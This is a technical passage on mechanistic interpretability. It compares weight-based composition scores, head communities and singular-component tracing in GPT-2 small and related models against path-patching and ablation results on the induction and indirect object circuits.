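Wang also used the composition scores to divide all of GPT-2 small's heads into groups. He started with the 1,051 edges that were unusually strong for their type and distance. He linked two heads if at least one of the K-, Q- and V-composition edges between them was in this set, and weighted the link by the number of such edges, from 1 to 3. The resulting graph has 717 links and joins 133 of the 144 heads.

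He then ran the Louvain algorithm, a standard method for finding communities in networks. It looks for a division with high modularity, which measures how much more link weight lies inside the groups than one would expect from how well connected each head is:

$$\text{modularity} = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same group}}\left(w_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between heads $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the total weight of head $i$'s links, and $m$ is the total weight of all links. The subtracted term is the weight expected if links were placed at random while each head kept its total link weight.

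The algorithm produced five communities, with 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads. Each spans at least eight of the model's twelve layers. The modularity was 0.283, so the division is real, but many links cross between communities. The result depends on a random seed. Nine of ten seeds gave five communities and one gave six, and the partitions agreed fairly well with the original (an average adjusted Rand index of 0.84, where 1 means identical).

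All five induction heads were in the same community for every seed. In the original partition, that community had 30 heads. If the five heads were assigned at random to communities of the same sizes, they would all land in the same one about once in 440 tries. But the induction heads are in neighbouring layers and do similar things, so they probably read from the same senders, which is enough to group them even if they do not interact with each other.

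### Ablating the induction community

Wang then tested whether this community does the model's copying. Each prompt contained 128 random tokens followed by the same tokens repeated. The model cannot predict the random tokens the first time but can copy them the second time, so he measured copying as the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. In the intact model, the losses were 12.61 and 0.21 nats (natural-logarithm units), a difference of 12.40.

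He replaced the output of all 30 heads with its average over the prompts and positions, which removes anything that depends on the text or the token's position. This eliminated 94.7% of the difference. The loss on the first block hardly changed, while the loss on the second rose to 11.76, so the model had stopped copying. For comparison, he ablated five random sets of 30 heads, each matching the community's number of heads in each layer. Their median effect was 1.9% and the largest was 4.9%. Ablating the community also raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, so the model uses these heads for more than copying.

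Wang ablated the equivalent community in five other models, including GPT-Neo-125M, an open model about the size of GPT-2 small. The table gives the share of copying removed. One kind of random control matches the community's number of heads in each layer, and the other matches only its total and uses heads outside it.

| Model | Heads in community | Five top induction heads | Whole community | Control matched by layer | Control matched by size |
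|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

GPT-2 medium is the clearest replication. Its community contains about an eighth of the model's heads, removing the control heads has almost no effect, and removing only the top five induction heads has little effect. The grouping therefore found heads that a search for individual induction heads would have missed.

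The result for GPT-2 large is weaker. The community contains a quarter of all heads, and removing a random quarter eliminates about a fifth of the copying. The figure for removing the community exceeds 100% because the ablated model does worse on the repeated block than on the first one. Loss on the first block also rose, from 12.56 to 14.73, and loss on ordinary text rose by 4.8 nats. Much of the model has stopped working, so the experiment provides little evidence that these heads specialise in copying.

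Wang discounts the GPT-Neo result because ablating random heads damages copying nearly as much as ablating the community. In Pythia-2.8B, the community includes more than half the heads in each of 17 layers, so a control matched by layer has to reuse 222 community heads. Ablating that control removed 90.5% of the copying, while ablating 443 heads from outside the community removed 2.9%. The heads needed for copying are therefore inside the community, but the community contains 43% of the model's heads.

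He used the weights to group the heads into communities, but ablated only the community with the induction heads, because he already knew what it should do. It is unknown whether the other four communities in GPT-2 small correspond to any function.

### What a community ablation shows about one edge

Ablating 30 heads removes everything they write, including what they send to MLPs, to heads in other communities and directly to the logits. Copying would collapse even if the 30 heads never read one another's output and each contributed to copying separately. The graph also ignores the direction and type of each edge. The ablation therefore supports the grouping but does not confirm any particular edge within it.

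Wang also ablated parts of the community in GPT-2 small, which gives some information about one sender:

| Heads ablated | Number | Copying removed | Median control | Largest control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| The other 24 heads that are not induction heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |
| Those 24 and 4.11 | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| The five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
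| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

Head 4.11 has the highest K-composition score with every induction head, yet removing it reduces the model's copying by only 1.9%. Removing the other 24 heads reduces copying by 13.5%, less than removing one of the random sets does. Removing all 25 reduces it by 72.9%, so most of the loss appears only when 4.11 and the others are removed together. This is what happens when several heads can supply the same information. Head 5.6 may be one of the substitutes, because the projection kernel also connects it to induction heads, but Wang's experiment does not identify the substitutes.

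The five induction heads and the other 25 show the opposite pattern. Their separate effects add up to 133.7%, more than the 94.7% from removing all 30 together. This is expected if the two sets are successive steps in one process, because removing either step breaks the process. So whether the separate effects add up to more or less than the joint effect depends on how the researcher divides the heads.

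The model copies almost normally without 4.11, so intervening on only its edge to the keys of 5.5 would probably have little effect on this task. The high weight score would then look like a false positive, even if 4.11 normally supplies much of the key. A better test, which Wang did not run, would cut all the selected edges among the 30 heads while leaving the heads' other outputs intact, then compare the damage with that from cutting the same number of unselected edges between the same heads.

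His neuron experiment comes somewhat closer to testing the scores. He ranked GPT-2 small's 36,864 MLP neurons by their combined scores with the five induction heads. Ablating the top 100 removed only 0.6% of the copying, but ablating the top 1,000 removed 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers. In Pythia-160m, ablating the top 1,000 removed 37.1%, compared with 5.1% for random ones, though it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.42 nats. High-scoring neurons therefore matter for copying as a group, but the ablation removes each neuron's whole output, so part of the effect could come from routes that bypass the induction heads.

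### Deleting two directions from the residual stream

Instead of scoring pairs, Wang also looked for directions of the residual stream that many heads share. Let $X$ stand for any query, key, value or output matrix of any head, or for a matrix that converts tokens or positions into vectors or vectors into logits. He added these together after scaling each to the same total size:

$$S = \sum_X \frac{XX^\top}{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top)}$$

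The eigenvectors of $S$ with the largest eigenvalues are the directions that these matrices read and write most. He chose the two of the top ten that overlap most with position information relative to token information, since induction depends on token order. He then removed those two directions from the residual stream before every layer and before the logits, so no head could use them.

GPT-2 has a matrix of position embeddings, so this selection uses only weights. The Pythia models have no such matrix, so Wang ran them on random tokens and averaged the middle-layer vectors at each position. The table compares his two directions with the top two principal components of the model's activations on ordinary text, a standard way to find important directions. Each cell gives the share of copying removed, then the rise in loss (in nats) on ordinary text.

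| Model | Wang's two directions | Top two activation components |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3%, +1.6 | 87.4%, +7.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5%, +3.4 | 88.5%, +7.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8%, +1.3 | 86.6%, +3.4 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8%, +8.1 | 42.0%, +3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9%, +9.7 | 78.0%, +7.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5%, +8.6 | 84.5%, +8.2 |

Deleting two random directions removed at most 3% of the copying in these models. Wang excluded GPT-Neo, where random deletions removed 60–98%. Choosing the directions by position matters. In Pythia-160m, deleting the two directions with the largest eigenvalues instead removed only 46% of the copying.

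The deletion affects all heads at once, so it can't show which pairs communicate along these directions. Its effect is also more specific to copying in some models than in others. In GPT-2 small, the loss rose only from 12.56 to 12.84 on the first block of random tokens, but from 0.25 to 11.89 on the repeat. The loss on ordinary text still rose by 1.6 nats, which means the model gives the correct token about a fifth of its former probability, on a geometric average. In the Pythia models, the loss on ordinary text rose by 8 to 10 nats. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8 nats, so the deletion ruined nearly all of these models' predictions, not only their copying.

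## The indirect object circuit: what the weights predict and what interventions find

The indirect object circuit is a harder test for weight scores than the induction circuit because it depends on all three kinds of composition and its heads are spread from layer 0 to layer 11 of GPT-2 small, with MLPs between them. Researchers have judged the scores against the connections that Wang and colleagues found by path patching.

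### The connections that path patching found

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first patched the path from each head to the logits and found the name movers and the negative name movers. They then treated the name movers as receivers and patched the path from each earlier head to their queries. The S-inhibition heads had the largest effects, so they used those as the next receivers and continued back to the previous-token heads.

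| Receiver's input | Position | Senders that help the model answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Queries of name movers | "to" | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Values of S-inhibition heads | second "John" | 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 |
| Keys of S-inhibition heads | second "John" | 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 |
| Keys of induction heads | word after the first "John" | 2.2, 4.11 |

Of the three inputs to the S-inhibition heads, the values mattered most and the queries had no significant effect. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 also affected the keys, but in the opposite direction. Patching the queries of the induction heads had no significant effect either, so the circuit does not seem to use Q-composition for induction.

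The paper shows the effect of each edge only as a colour in a heatmap. It does give numbers for whole heads. Wang and colleagues kept only the 26 circuit heads working, knocked out an entire class, and then put one head of that class back:

| Class | Logit difference without the class | With one head put back |
|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition | 0.24 | 8.10: 1.01; 7.9: 0.92; 8.6: 0.86; 7.3: 0.43 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.60 | 0.1: 1.90; 0.10: 1.66; 3.0: 1.05 |
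| Induction | 0.97 | 5.5: 2.12; 6.9: 1.46 |
| Previous-token | 1.31 | 4.11: 2.28; 2.2: 1.75 |

With no class removed, the same experiment gives a logit difference of 2.62. This is below the 3.10 implied by the finding that the circuit keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference, so comparisons within the table are safer than the absolute values. The S-inhibition heads matter most as a class, and head 7.3 contributes the least of the four. But a knockout removes everything a head writes, so these numbers are only a rough guide to the strength of any one edge.

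Wang and colleagues also measured what the S-inhibition heads send. They replaced the output of all four heads with their output on sentences where they had changed either the name that repeats or the position of its first mention. Exchanging the positions of the two names took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, and changing the names at random took it to 2.45. Across six such combinations, a simple sum fits well:

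$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the position information is unchanged and −1 if it is inverted. $t$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Position therefore has more than twice the effect of the name.

### Why the list is an imperfect answer key

A weight score that ranks these edges highly has found real connections, but it may also be right about other edges it ranks highly, because Wang and colleagues did not test every edge. They left out the keys and values of the name movers, reasoning that the values just copy names and that the keys at "Mary" come too early in the sentence to hold much information about the task. They also did not trace what feeds the backup name movers.

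The list also omits the role of MLPs in the task. Knocking out the first MLP reverses the sign of the logit difference, and knocking out all the others together changes it to −1.1. Some of the listed edges may therefore work partly through MLPs, which a score for two heads does not account for.

The answers also come from one narrow task. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. Inserting a sentence about John instead did not cause this problem. When "Mary" appears twice, the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which the original analysis does not cover.

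Some evidence suggests that the same heads matter in other tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) applied path patching to GPT-2 medium on the indirect object task and on a task about the colours of objects. The two circuits shared about 78% of their heads. But GPT-2 medium may work somewhat differently from GPT-2 small. In a preliminary look at the larger model, Wang and colleagues found that some heads with a direct effect on the logits did not attend to either name.

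Wang and colleagues also did not check their edges against the weights. They list a weight analysis of the induction heads, like the one by Elhage and colleagues, among the validations they did not have time to do.

### Whole matrices and single components

*Talking Heads* made such a comparison for one example of each kind of composition: V-composition between duplicate-token head 3.0 and S-inhibition head 7.9, Q-composition between the S-inhibition heads and name mover 9.9, and K-composition between head 4.11 and induction head 5.5.

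Whole-matrix scores were too noisy to pick out these pairs, but scores for single components did better. Each of the four S-inhibition heads has one component, like 8.6.2, that scores far above the rest with the queries of head 9.9. Head 3.0 has two such components for V-composition, and head 4.11 has none.

This tests whether a score can explain a connection that researchers already know about. Because the pairs came from the path patching results, the test does not show how often heads outside the circuit would also have an outlying component.

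### Deleting a component from the weights

To test whether the components that stand out carry the signal, *Talking Heads* deleted one component at a time by setting its singular value in the sender's OV matrix to zero. It then measured the inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". The score would be 1 if 9.9 attended only to "Mary" and −1 if it attended only to "John". In the intact model it averages about 0.7.

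Deleting the component with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score by 7–14%, with the other three S-inhibition heads left intact. The exception was head 7.3, where the deletion had little effect. This agrees with the knockouts by Wang and colleagues, in which 7.3 was the least useful S-inhibition head. Its high composition score may still reflect a real connection that adds little when the other three heads are intact.

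The reverse experiment, which kept only the top-scoring component of each S-inhibition head, better shows how much these components carry. The inhibition score was about 0.3, so four of the heads' 256 components preserved a little under half of the original score. Keeping the component with the largest singular value in each head instead left only 0.04. The channel in head 7.9 is component 7.9.6, which is only the seventh largest in that head. A component's match with the receiver is therefore a good guide to whether it carries this signal, unlike its size.

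Deleting a component changes the sender's output for every later head, not just 9.9. Some of the effect could therefore reach 9.9 through another head, for example from 7.9 through 8.6. The experiment also does not show whether the change in attention affects the model's answer.

### What the components carry

*Talking Heads* also replaced a head's whole output with a vector along a single component's output direction and varied the vector's length. The test used 200 sentences, half with the right name first and half with it second. Scaling 8.10.1 down increased inhibition when "John" came first and decreased it when "Mary" came first, and scaling it up did the opposite. The component therefore controls whether 9.9 avoids the first name or the second, whichever names they are. Random heads and other components did not have this effect.

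This matches the position signal that Wang and colleagues found by patching. They also found a weaker signal about the name itself. A single direction could not easily encode that signal for the 100 names in their sentences. If it is spread over many components, as the signal from head 4.11 to head 5.5 may be, a search for outliers will miss it.

Two further measurements concern the answer. The researchers patched the S-inhibition components with their values from a nearly identical sentence, and compared their results with figures that Makelov and colleagues had published for a baseline and for a direction optimised for the purpose:

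| What was patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers that switched to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition components from the weights | 97.5% | 35% |
| Baseline of Makelov and colleagues | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found by optimisation | 111.5% | 45.1% |

A reduction of 100% means that the model no longer prefers either name on average, so patching the components removed almost all of its preference. The optimised direction did somewhat better, but the optimiser used the task's data, while the other directions came from the weights. The subspace illusion is less of a worry for those other directions, since nobody chose them by searching for a large effect. Even so, the researchers knew from interventions which heads to look at.

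### The same pattern in Pythia-160m

*Talking Heads* repeated part of the analysis in Pythia-160m. Path patching on the indirect object task gave evidence of one S-inhibition head, 6.6, which affects a name mover, 9.5. As in GPT-2 small, a single component, 6.6.2, dominates the signal. Pythia's induction head 4.11, which is unrelated to the GPT-2 head with the same number, has a high V-composition score with 6.6.2.

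The V-composition result is easier to interpret because Pythia's rotary position embeddings complicate Q- and K-composition scores. The researchers left the route from head 4.11 to head 9.5 for later work, so nobody has confirmed by intervention that the model uses it.

The researchers also added the fully trained 6.6.2 matrix to the corresponding head in earlier Pythia checkpoints. This strengthened inhibition, and subtracting the matrix weakened it. The component therefore affects the name mover even while the model's other weights are still changing.

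### Recovering the circuit from a known component

*Talking Heads* reports that its method finds the signal for almost the full indirect object circuit from the weights alone. The method starts from 7.9.6 and ranks earlier heads by how strongly they write to it and later heads by how strongly they read from it. Heads from the known circuit stand out more clearly than with whole matrices.

But the starting point came from running the model, which is how Wang and colleagues had found that 7.9 is an S-inhibition head and that it affects 9.9. Without that information, a researcher would have to start from all 9,216 components in the OV matrices of GPT-2 small, and the composition score does not show which of them belong to an interesting circuit. *Talking Heads* also judged the recovery by eye and did not count how many heads outside the circuit ranked as highly as those inside it. Its result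 shows that a known component can lead to other parts of the same circuit, and researchers could test such leads by patching.

### Head 8.3 and the name mover

*Talking Heads* used the same method to rank all the heads in layers 0 to 8 by their best component's score with the queries of 9.9. Besides the S-inhibition heads, four others had a component that stood out (6.1.1, 6.2.5, 6.7.3 and 8.3.0). Of all the heads' components, 8.3.0 scored highest, but deleting it changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01, and path patching had not identified 8.3 as one of the four heads that affect the name movers' queries.

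The high score could be a false positive, meaning that the two heads' weights overlap but the model doesn't use the overlap. Or 8.3 could influence 9.9 on other kinds of text. The tiny effect on the indirect object task fits both explanations, since 8.3 may output nothing relevant on those sentences.

To look for another function, the researchers examined where 8.3 attends in ordinary web text. It often attended to a word that could plausibly come next, so they suspected that it points 9.9 to words worth copying. They tested this in several ways:

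- **Copying.** Wang and colleagues had a test for whether a head promotes the word it attends to. Head 9.9 passes it 100% of the time and 8.3 never does, so 8.3 is not a name mover itself.
- **Inhibition.** Scaling 8.3.0 in the indirect object sentences changed 9.9's attention somewhat, but not in the way that the S-inhibition components did.
- **Relevance.** The researchers wrote 84 pairs of sentences that mentioned a noun and then a verb that either suited it or did not, such as "eating" or "drinking" after "pork". Head 8.3 put about 35% of its attention on the noun when the verb suited it and about 5% when it did not.
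- **Steering.** On web text where 8.3 attended strongly to some word, they added the output direction of 8.3.0, multiplied by −1000, to the residual stream. The attention of 9.9 to that word rose from 9% to 12% on average, but the change was inconsistent from one example to the next.

The relevance test is good evidence that 8.3 tracks which words fit the context, but only the steering test involves 9.9, and its result is weak. The steering multiplier is also ten times the largest value the researchers used when steering with S-inhibition components on a different task. A response to such strong steering shows that 9.9 can read this direction, which the composition score already suggested, but not that 8.3 normally writes enough along it to matter.

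The researchers offer one reason the steering effect might look smaller than it is. For a phrase such as "the corridor", head 8.3 attends to "corridor", but a head that copies the phrase should first attend to "the". Their measurement would count attending to "the" as a failure.

A more direct experiment would cut the edge from 8.3 to the queries of 9.9 on web text where 8.3 is active, and check whether 9.9 attends to different positions. Until someone does this, the evidence for a hidden function is mostly what 8.3 does by itself.

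### Grading the projection kernel

Yamagiwa and colleagues tested weight scores on the whole model, without starting from a known component. For each of the three inputs, they ranked all 9,504 pairs of heads by a score and checked whether the heads in the top pairs belonged to the classes of the indirect object circuit. They counted 36 of the 144 heads as correct, including the previous-token and induction heads they added to the original labels.

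At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of the heads so far that belong to a class, and recall is the share of all 36 such heads that the ranking has reached. The area under the curve of precision against recall is 1 for a perfect ranking. For a random ranking it is about 0.25, because a quarter of the heads belong to a class.

The table also includes a simplified composition score that multiplies only the sender's output matrix and the receiver's query, key or value matrix. It keeps the singular values of those two matrices but leaves out the other half of each head.

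| Model | Score | Queries | Keys | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 |
| | Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 |
| | Simplified composition score | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 |
| BLOOM-560M | Projection kernel | 0.358 | 0.283 | 0.164 |
| | Composition score | 0.151 | 0.157 | 0.114 |
| | Simplified composition score | 0.266 | 0.261 | 0.145 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | Projection kernel | 0.247 | 0.369 | 0.137 |
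| | Composition score | 0.140 | 0.275 | 0.156 |
| | Simplified composition score | 0.152 | 0.379 | 0.135 |

In GPT-2 small, the kernel beats the composition score on all three inputs. The composition score does no better than a random ranking for queries and values. The kernel does much better than the composition score for queries and keys, but its area for values is only slightly above chance.

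The simplified score helps explain the difference. For queries and keys in GPT-2 small, it is barely better than the full composition score, so most of the kernel's gain there comes from ignoring singular values. In BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, much of the gain comes from leaving out the other half of each head. In Qwen2, the simplified score is slightly better than the kernel for keys, and the full composition score is the best of the three for values. Areas cannot be compared between models because the chance level depends on the share of heads with a label.

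Linear CKA and Procrustes similarity, two general measures of similarity between matrices, scored higher than the kernel for values in GPT-2 small, with areas of 0.409 and 0.428. They also scored higher for values in BLOOM, but lower for queries and keys in all three models. The kernel had the highest average over queries, keys and values in every model.

### Class membership and measured effects

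This test counts a pair in a score's favour if both heads have a label, even though the question is whether the first head affects the second. For example, the kernel gives a high Q-composition value to name mover 10.0 and backup name mover 11.2. The ranking gets credit for this pair because both heads have labels, but the path patching experiments never used 11.2 as a receiver.

A score can also do well while missing the edges that matter. Head 5.5 counts as found if it appears in a high-ranking pair with any other head, even if its edge to the S-inhibition heads ranks last. Yamagiwa and colleagues also took some labels from other data, identifying the additional induction and previous-token heads by their attention on random tokens. Part of the kernel's good result for keys therefore reflects the induction circuit in general.

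The kernel's top-ranking edges allow a more direct comparison with the path patching results. This table sets them beside the component scores from *Talking Heads*:

| Connection | Path patching | Component scores | Projection kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads to queries of name movers | all four senders matter | one component of each sender stands out | 8.10 to 9.6 in the top 20 |
| Duplicate-token and induction heads to values of S-inhibition heads | 0.1, 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9 matter | two components of 3.0 stand out | none in the top 20 |
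| Duplicate-token and induction heads to keys of S-inhibition heads | 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 help | not tested | none in the top 30 |
| Previous-token heads to keys of induction heads | 2.2 and 4.11 matter | nothing stands out for 4.11 and 5.5 | edges from 4.11 in the top 20 |
| 8.3 to queries of 9.9 | no effect reported | highest score of any head | not reported |

Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that the kernel misses the edges from duplicate-token and induction heads to the keys of S-inhibition heads, where its values are small. In path patching, the edges to the values of S-inhibition heads were more important, but the kernel's top 20 does not contain those either. The only V-composition edge in the top 20 whose heads are both labeled goes from head 10.0 to head 11.3.

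A likely reason is that the signal is too narrow, since the channel in 3.0 uses only two components. Two shared directions add at most 2 to a kernel that can reach 64, which may not be enough to put a pair in the top 20. The component scores have the opposite weakness, since they miss the broad overlap between 4.11 and the induction heads.

The missing key edges reappear when a method uses the model's activations. *Every Component Is a Lookup* traced contributions on 100 prompts in GPT-2 small and ranked the earlier heads that feed the keys of S-inhibition heads. Induction heads appeared in 93% of the traces, with a median rank of 5, and duplicate-token heads in 91%, with a median rank of 4. These figures exclude layer 0. When the researchers included it, its two duplicate-token heads moved to the top, but they also did so on sentences without a repeated name, so their rank is weak evidence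 that they matter for this task. The rankings also measure contribution, not causal effect.

### The missing edge-by-edge comparison

No published work appears to correlate weight scores with path patching effects across every edge, which would be the most direct comparison. In GPT-2 small, this would take about 5.7 million runs of the model on short sentences, one for each combination of 28,512 edges and 200 pairs of prompts. Most of the effects would be close to zero, so a correlation over all edges would mainly compare noise. It would be more informative to rank the senders for one receiver at a time, or to check how many of the edges with the strongest measured effects also rank near the top by weight score.

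The closest work to such a study examines directions rather than pairs of heads. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) calculates from the weights how well later directions in a model align with what a chosen core part writes. It then intervenes on the core and measures how strongly each direction responds. The rank correlation between the two was between 0.55 and 0.82, so the weights predicted fairly well which directions would respond most, but not how large the responses would be or whether a direction would pass on the core's signal or counteract it.

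That correlation may not be specific to the connection with the core. The weight statistic correlated about as well (0.68 to 0.86) with how much each direction mattered in the unaltered model, and the paper does not claim that the weights encode the response separately from this importance. A study of individual connections between heads would need a similar check, because an important receiver may show large effects from all its senders.

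*Circuit Insights* (2025) compares weights with a circuit for a single prompt, "The team completed all", using learned features instead of heads. Two of the strongest connections in the weights also appear in the prompt's circuit, along with other connections that depend on the preceding words. Franco and Crovella used both weights and activations to build a graph of the connections between heads in the indirect object task.

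## Connections that change with the prompt

*Talking Heads* chose components such as 8.6.2 by their weight scores and used the same ones for every sentence. Franco and Crovella also split a head's matrix into components, but identified the relevant ones separately for each prompt. Their method, singular vector tracing, needs no counterfactual prompt. It runs the model once on a prompt and uses the recorded activations to calculate which components produced a given attention score and which earlier heads wrote along them.

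### Choosing components by what they contribute

Suppose head 9.9 attends from "to" (position $i$) to "Mary" (position $j$), and we want to know which senders caused this.

1. Put the biases into the QK matrix. GPT-2 adds a constant vector to every query and key. Appending a 1 to each residual stream vector, and one row and one column to the matrix, turns the score into a single product $\tilde{x}_i^\top \Omega\, \tilde{x}_j$. The enlarged matrix $\Omega$ still has rank at most 64.
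2. Split $\Omega$ by singular value decomposition. Component $k$ has a singular value $\sigma_k$, a query direction $u_k$ and a key direction $v_k$.
3. Calculate what each component adds to this one score, which is $\sigma_k\,(\tilde{x}_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot \tilde{x}_j)$. The 64 numbers add up to the score.
4. Find the largest set of components whose contributions sum to zero or less, and drop it as noise. Call the remaining set $S$.
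5. Project each earlier head's output onto the directions in $S$, using the query directions for what it wrote at $i$ and the key directions for what it wrote at $j$.

For example, suppose seven components contribute 10, 7, 3, 2, 1, −2 and −5, a total of 16. The last five sum to −1, and adding the 7 would make the sum positive, so those five count as noise. The remaining 10 and 7 sum to 17, close to the true score.

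In step 5, a sender that wrote the vector $o_i$ at the destination gets the contribution

$$c = \sum_{k \in S} \sqrt{\sigma_k}\; u_k \cdot o_i$$

after scaling by the receiver's layer normalisation divisor. Taking the square root of the singular value assigns half of its effect to the query side and half to the key side. The formula leaves out how strongly the token at $j$ excites each component, so it estimates the sender's influence and does not give its exact share of the score.

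### Which components a head uses

Head 8.6 uses about the same six components on most of the 256 indirect object sentences that Franco and Crovella tested. In one of their examples, its attention score between two tokens is 28.1 and its attention weight is about 0.83, and a few components make up nearly all of the score. These components stand out only when the method takes into account what the two tokens contain, and they aren't simply the ones with the largest singular values.

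A head uses one small, consistent set of components when it attends to a token and a completely different one, also small and consistent, when it does not. The weights are the same in both cases, so the prompt determines which set is active.

Heads also differ in how many components they use. The previous-token head 4.11 relies mainly on one, which makes sense because it only has to detect that two tokens are adjacent. The duplicate-token head 3.0 uses many, because any part of a token's representation can help it check whether two tokens are identical.

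This pattern concerns what determines where the two heads attend. It reverses for the signals they send. Head 3.0's signal to an S-inhibition head fits into two components, while 4.11's signal to the induction heads is probably spread over many. "Narrow" and "broad" therefore describe either where a head attends or what it sends, not the head as a whole.

A score computed from the weights has to give each of the receiver's components a fixed share. Suppose a receiver spreads its squared weight evenly over 64 components. Sender A writes along only one of their query directions, and sender B spreads its output evenly over 20 others. Both have a Q-composition score of 0.125:

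$$C_A^2 = \tfrac{1}{64} \times 1 = \tfrac{1}{64}, \qquad C_B^2 = 20 \times \tfrac{1}{64} \times \tfrac{1}{20} = \tfrac{1}{64}$$

If a sentence's keys match only A's component, A changes the receiver's attention and B doesn't. On another sentence, the reverse could be true. Scoring A's component separately, as 8.6.2 does, would make it stand out but would not show which sentences have keys that match it.

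### Tracing the indirect object circuit

To trace a circuit, Franco and Crovella apply these steps repeatedly. They start at the name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 and consider only cases where a head puts more than half its attention on one token. For each of the two positions, they keep the smallest set of senders whose contributions make up at least 70% of the total. If a sender also attends mostly to one token, they trace its inputs in the same way.

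With all 64 components included, many earlier heads seem to contribute to the queries of heads 9.9 and 10.0, and the S-inhibition heads do not stand out. Without the noise components, 8.6 stands out for both receivers, and 7.3 and 7.9 are also visible for 9.9. A full trace with all components misses most of the known circuit, and its worst errors are connections between early and late layers.

The researchers compared the edges that occurred more than 170 times in the trace over the 256 sentences with the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found. Only 16 of that circuit's 26 heads could appear, because tracing backwards from the name movers cannot reach the negative or backup name movers. These edges involved 21 heads, including 11 of those 16, which gives a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.69.

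These figures count heads, not edges, so a head counts as found even if the trace connects it to the wrong partner. The precision is also hard to interpret, because the ten additional heads could be errors or real parts of the circuit that path patching missed. The full trace includes head 2.8, which earlier work had not discussed. It attends to the sentence's verb and feeds both 4.11 and 8.6. Ablating its outgoing edges changed the model's performance, which suggests that at least this additional head is part of the circuit.

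The trace also covers the keys of the name movers, which Wang and colleagues left out. It shows heads adding relevant information to the token "Mary" very early in the model.

### Ablating and boosting single edges

A trace shows which senders raised an attention score, but not whether the model's answer depends on them. To test this, Franco and Crovella either subtracted the part of a sender's output that lies along the receiver's selected directions (ablation) or added it a second time (boosting). They made each change either in the receiver's input alone (a local intervention) or in the sender's output (a global one).

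A control intervention used the same number of the receiver's components, chosen at random from those the method had dropped. For almost all the edges tested, ablation with the selected components lowered the logit difference and boosting raised it. Edges with larger contributions generally had larger effects. An effect in both directions is better evidence than an ablation alone, because almost any damage to a model can lower its performance but few random changes improve it.

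The control shows that the selected directions matter more than other directions the receiver could read. It does not test the choice of senders, which would require intervening on edges that the trace left out.

Name mover 9.6 was an exception. Locally ablating its incoming edges lowered its attention scores, as expected, but improved the model's performance, and boosting those edges made performance worse. The improvement was proportional to the fall in attention. Self-repair could explain the improvement only if it more than compensated for the ablation. Franco and Crovella suggest that 9.6 may have a different role from the other name movers. Globally ablating the same signals did lower performance, perhaps because other heads also used them.

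Ablating several edges at once gave some information about structure, because the effects often added up for parallel edges but often did not for edges along one chain. For instance, ablating all the traced outputs of heads 0.9 and 0.11 globally did more damage than ablating those of either head alone. Ablating the same outputs only at the receivers' inputs had a smaller effect, which the researchers attribute to redundant paths.

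The trace ignores MLPs, heads that divide their attention, and components that lower the attention score. Franco and Crovella observed that strongly negative components help determine when a head does not attend to a token, so a sender that prevents attention would not appear in the trace. Showing that an omitted edge does not matter also requires intervention.

### ACC++ and the attention weight

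Franco and Crovella later developed a related method called ACC, for attention-causal communication. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (February 2026) introduces an improved version, ACC++. ACC++ works with the attention weight after the softmax, and it chooses senders and directions together, whereas ACC chose them separately.

ACC++ first projects the embedding and the output of every earlier head and MLP onto each of the receiver's 64 directions. Each pair of source and direction is a candidate signal. A receiver in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has about 7,500 candidates on its query side.

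The method then ranks the candidates by integrated gradients. Let $C_{ij}$ be what candidate $i$ adds to the attention score of source token $j$, and let $p(t)$ be the attention pattern after multiplying all the scores by $t$. The rank of candidate $i$ for source token $s$ depends on

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 p_s(t)\left(C_{is} - \sum_j C_{ij}\,p_j(t)\right)dt$$

The bracket compares what the candidate adds to token $s$ with the attention-weighted average of what it adds to all tokens. If the candidate adds the same amount to every token, the bracket is zero, as it should be, because such a contribution cancels in the softmax. Franco and Crovella's earlier rule would have counted that contribution.

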